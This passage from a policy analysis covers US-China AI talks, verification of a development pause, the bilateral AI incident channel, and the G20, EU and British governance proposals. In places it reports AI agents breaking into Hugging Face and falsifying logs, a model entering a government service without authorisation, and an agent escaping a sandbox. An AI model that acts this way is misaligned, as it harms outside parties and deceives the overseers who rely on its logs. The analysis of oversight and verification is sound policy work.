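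This supports Amodei's claim that a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. It also supports his critics, because halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead but makes the rival more hostile may therefore achieve little. This strengthens Falcucci's complaint that Amodei had insulted the country he hopes to negotiate with.

Adding more teams can also increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. The danger rises too when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind will take risks it might otherwise avoid. This is a theoretical result from a very simple model, with only one race and no agreements between teams. It is still a reason for caution about league tables of the two countries' AI models, which may frighten both sides without letting either check on the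 other.

### Can anyone verify a pause?

The worked example requires the chance of successful cheating to be low, and nobody has shown that inspectors could keep it low between America and China. Most proposals begin with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and few companies can make the best ones. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, that developers keep records of the training, and that governments track where the chips go. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots fit the declared training and whether any chips were missing.

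*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) found that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with such agreements. These rely on security features inside AI chips, on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and on people, including whistleblowers. If several methods are used together, a cheat has to beat all of them. However, much of the equipment still has to be developed, and both governments would have to trust it.

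Counting chips is also a weak measure because companies keep finding ways to do more with the same number. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from these efficiency gains. In November, Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies instead publish each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so that they could agree on common limits. OpenAI published its own figures first, even though they help its competitors.

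Perplexity alone would be a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. It reflects only the first stage of training, and results are hard to compare between companies that use different data and methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A speed limit based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Perplexity has started to change again since GPT-5.3, so it may now be more useful alongside other measures.

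People inside the companies could catch much of what instruments miss. Amodei calls his embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and they may well work at companies in San Francisco. A deal with China would require Beijing to admit foreign inspectors to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Washington to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic. Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, with some reason. A more realistic version might use each country's own evaluators, with chip monitoring to check whether they are honest.

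Inspectors' speed matters as much as their accuracy. If the US lead is three months and inspectors take six months to discover cheating, the US will already have lost its lead. A longer lead gives inspectors more time, so weaker verification becomes acceptable. This is the best reason for Amodei to want a longer lead, although he mostly stresses the breathing room it would give American companies.

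### Would a pause freeze the gap for everyone else?

The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reported during the week of the BRICS summit that many developing countries hope AI will let them skip entire stages of development. A pause could threaten that hope, because it would leave the countries with the best models ahead of everyone else. The BRICS leaders did not raise this objection in their declaration, but it follows easily from what they wrote about access.

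The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including China and Russia, and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. India never signed because it considers the treaty discriminatory. It could see an AI treaty written by America and China alone in much the same way.

The worked example shows why the objection has force for China. With the same values, staying behind is worth 60 to the follower and overtaking is worth 100. If the follower races at 10% risk with no hope of overtaking, its expected value is 54. A joint pause at 5% risk that preserves the ranking is slightly better, at 57. But racing is better for the follower if it thinks it has more than about a one-in-twelve chance of overtaking, and Chinese leaders surely rate their chances higher than that. On these numbers, Beijing would want something in return for a pause that kept America ahead,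 most obviously relief from the chip controls.

Brazil and Ethiopia have almost no chance of overtaking anyone at the frontier, so a joint pause would suit them better than a race, but only if they could keep using and improving AI below the limit. A cap on the most capable models need not hold back a country far below it. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less, so poorer countries could keep gaining for some time after the leaders had stopped, which would narrow the gap.

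A pause would freeze the gap if governments enforced it by restricting everybody. Licences that only rich companies could afford, chip controls on countries without a frontier laboratory, and a ban on releasing weights at levels the leaders had already reached would all do this. In June, Washington let American organisations back into Mythos 5 before others, which showed how easily a safety measure can treat customers differently by nationality. A treaty could meet much of the objection by limiting only new capabilities above the present frontier and guaranteeing other countries access to the models below it. But some of those models can already hack, so the guarantee would have to exclude the most dangerous, and countries that had no part in building them would want a say in which ones are excluded.

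## The US-China incident channel and the British and EU proposals

At a summit in Washington from 23 to 25 September, after that month's warnings, Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other. The agreement was much more limited than a slowdown. The EU and Britain wanted rules or principles for every country, which is more ambitious and much further from happening.

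### From Beijing to Washington

The channel did not begin as a response to Coxon or Amodei. American and Chinese officials had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden, according to Xiao Qian's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who accused Amodei of protecting his company's advantage, nonetheless favours practical cooperation with Washington alongside competition.

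When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should resume talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington seems to have cared less at the time, since the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. By 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, officials were planning AI talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

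US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on the weekend before Xi's visit, during wider consultations on trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Hürriyet Daily News reports that the officials talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed the alert system for incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent concentrated on it in New York, less than a week after the US president had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

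### What each government published

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Washington summit came out late on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own account on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on the channel's name.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
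|---|---|---|
| The talks | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" |
| Next round | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" |
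| The name | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

Apart from the name, the wording is close enough to suggest that officials had settled the text together. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, but the ministry politely avoided adopting it in its reply, and Chinese officials still say AI. The difference has no practical effect as long as both names cover the same systems.

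The two governments differ more over what the talks are for. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the leaders had agreed to use them to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse covers what hackers and terrorists do with AI, but not a system that escapes its makers' control. Bessent's broader list of possible topics included agents that nobody controls and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

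Beijing also hopes the talks will lead to global governance of AI. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesperson, called them an "important pathway" and wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI. In October Wang Yi proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", as quoted in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already ruled this out, writing that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

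On the Saturday after the summit, Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" and told reporters that he did not want to share American technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. The agreed passages on AI contained no request for either country to slow down.

### How an incident channel would work

The main danger the channel could reduce is one government mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose AI agents in an American company's internal test break into a Chinese power company. The defenders would see skilled intruders working from American servers and naturally suspect American spies. The attack on Hugging Face would have looked deliberate too. Nearly 700 agents took part, and they falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A quick message from Washington,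 explaining that a test had gone wrong and how to block the agents, might prevent China from retaliating.

Accidents of this kind have already crossed borders. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia had little reason to suspect an attack by the United States, its ally, but a Chinese ministry in the same position would have had good reason to suspect one.

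The two governments have not published a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's test would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but Chan's probably would not. Neither would clearly cover the Australian case, because the victim was in a third country, or a model that copied itself around its own developer's network without getting out. A low threshold would produce many minor reports that each side could mine for intelligence, while with a high one the governments might report nothing until somebody is hurt.

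Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutes. Congress has apparently not created such a duty, so for now an American warning to Beijing could depend on a company choosing to inform Washington. In China, the safety official Hu Naying was still proposing incident reporting at the end of October.

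Bessent has promised swift notification but has not said how many hours that means. Faster notification between governments would not have helped much in July, because the delay was inside OpenAI, which missed the first signs in May. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks a warning should quickly reach both presidents in the gravest cases, such as when an AI system has affected the controls of nuclear weapons.

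A government that received a warning could block the agents, repair the flaw they were using, search its own networks for copies and refrain from retaliating. It could also learn what its rival's best models can do and which flaws they exploit. A sender worried about this will send warnings late or leave out the useful parts, which is why Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan would start with technical details that reveal little sensitive information.

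The receiver also has to believe the message. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could call it an accident, and the channel offers no way to check. Trust would have to come from a record of smaller warnings that turned out to be true, which is a good reason for the regular contact that *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends. Without such contact, one side may refuse a call from the other, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

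By mid-November the two governments had publicly agreed that the channel should exist and, according to Bessent, that warnings should be prompt. They had not announced a threshold, named who would staff the line or explained what should follow an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack.

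Even a complete incident channel would not limit AI development, because a company could report an accident and continue training the same model the same day. The closest Cold War precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. That agreement made clear which incidents required notification, which the AI channel does not, but it did not require either country to give up any warheads. The two countries agreed to limits on missiles separately the next year.

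The channel might make limits easier to negotiate later, because both governments would have their own evidence of how often AI systems escape and how much harm they do. It would do little once a system had escaped for good. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks the modest results in September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

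### Did the November round take place?

In remarks for a New York audience on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda went well beyond the September text, and such exchanges would be useful even without an incident. If American testers told their Chinese counterparts how an agent had got out of a sandbox, Chinese laboratories could close the same gap.

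A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the talks. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and AI was one of their subjects. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the White House meant this meeting when it promised an exchange by November. If so, the exchange took place, but the White House may have meant a working session of officials. There was no public sign of such a session by early December, and a one-hour meeting that also covered trade and Iran is a poor substitute for it.

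Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked in Shenzhen for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the foreign ministry did not describe any safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a larger result, an agreement on guardrails, but its account deserves caution because it doesn't explain what they are.

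Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. That remark was milder than his September posts, though he may have been thinking of hackers.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the one new commitment, and it is broader than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope is unclear because Bessent referred in the same sentence to "any military decisions" and "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might fall under the first but not the second.

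The military commitment covers how much authority commanders hand over to machines. It would reduce the chance of a war starting because a general trusted a program too much. But a promise not to delegate authority would not stop a system that acts without authorization, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

The American rule on Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres took effect on the day the leaders met. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military agreement. His claim is plausible for a promise that puts neither side at a disadvantage in the race, but less so for sharing test methods, since a good test also reveals what a model can do.

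### What Washington wants from the G20

The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU. Its leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The United States chairs the group and has used that position to keep it out of AI governance. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) reported on 1 September that the White House would press members not to create new oversight bodies.

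At a preparatory meeting in North Carolina, Kratsios promoted the "Carolina Principles". Countries that accept them agree to avoid entirely new AI regulations and to write rules only for truly novel situations. The Indian Express's *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation* reports that Kratsios said China had signed, but he did not provide a copy, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment. If he was right, Beijing signed a text that is hard to reconcile with Wang Yi's request for global rules. By contrast, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for safety tests for AI systems at the same meeting.

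The principles leave room to respond to an agent that attacks strangers on its own initiative, because such a situation is highly novel, but they do not require anyone to act. Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up most of their time, since the trade truce expires on 10 January. They could still publish a threshold for using the incident channel, which would require little of them.

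### The EU's call for global rules

The European Commission called for global rules on AI in the second week of September, before Xi's visit to Washington, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). The call isn't binding, but it carries some weight because the EU already has a law of a kind that neither the US nor China has adopted nationally. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses, and must report serious incidents to the Commission. The Commission can fine companies that don't comply.

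A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control among those risks. It gives companies between two and fifteen days to report an incident, depending on the harm. American and Chinese officials could use the same graded deadlines for their own channel. The Act does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and a company can largely avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe.

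EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, and by then the emphasis had shifted to competitiveness. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke of seven large computing centres costing about €30 billion and said Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological independence. Two weeks later the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe could fall further behind. These concerns are close to the BRICS leaders' position. The Dublin discussion is not known to have committed any government to a new safety measure.

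### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, went further on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Few heads of government have cited this concern as their own. It is also Amodei's main reason for wanting a slowdown, though Burnham did not ask for one.

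Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and will use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Most of this resembles what President Ramaphosa proposed in New Delhi, but Britain, as chair, can put the compact on the agenda.

The compact binds nobody for now, and it might not even if every member accepted it, because G20 leaders decide by consensus and their declarations are not law. An American president could probably accept much of Burnham's list without changing anything, since his government has agreed to exchange warnings with China and the leading American companies have promised to hire outside auditors. That makes agreement more likely but less valuable. The United States and China already recognised the danger of losing control of AI when they signed the Bletchley Declaration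 in 2023. A second declaration would add something only if governments promised specific actions by specific dates, such as passing a law on incident reporting.

Britain has not passed such a law itself. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is defensible because most frontier models come from California or China, where British inspectors have no authority. Strict limits in one medium-sized country could also push research elsewhere.

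There is a good case for waiting for international agreement before limiting the pace of development, because such limits work badly unless rivals accept them too. The case is much weaker for incident reporting and independent checks. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could require it to report escapes and admit independent evaluators without waiting for Trump or Xi. The law would put little burden on a company whose head has asked the G20 for safety tests, and once it was working, Burnham could ask the other G20 members to copy it.
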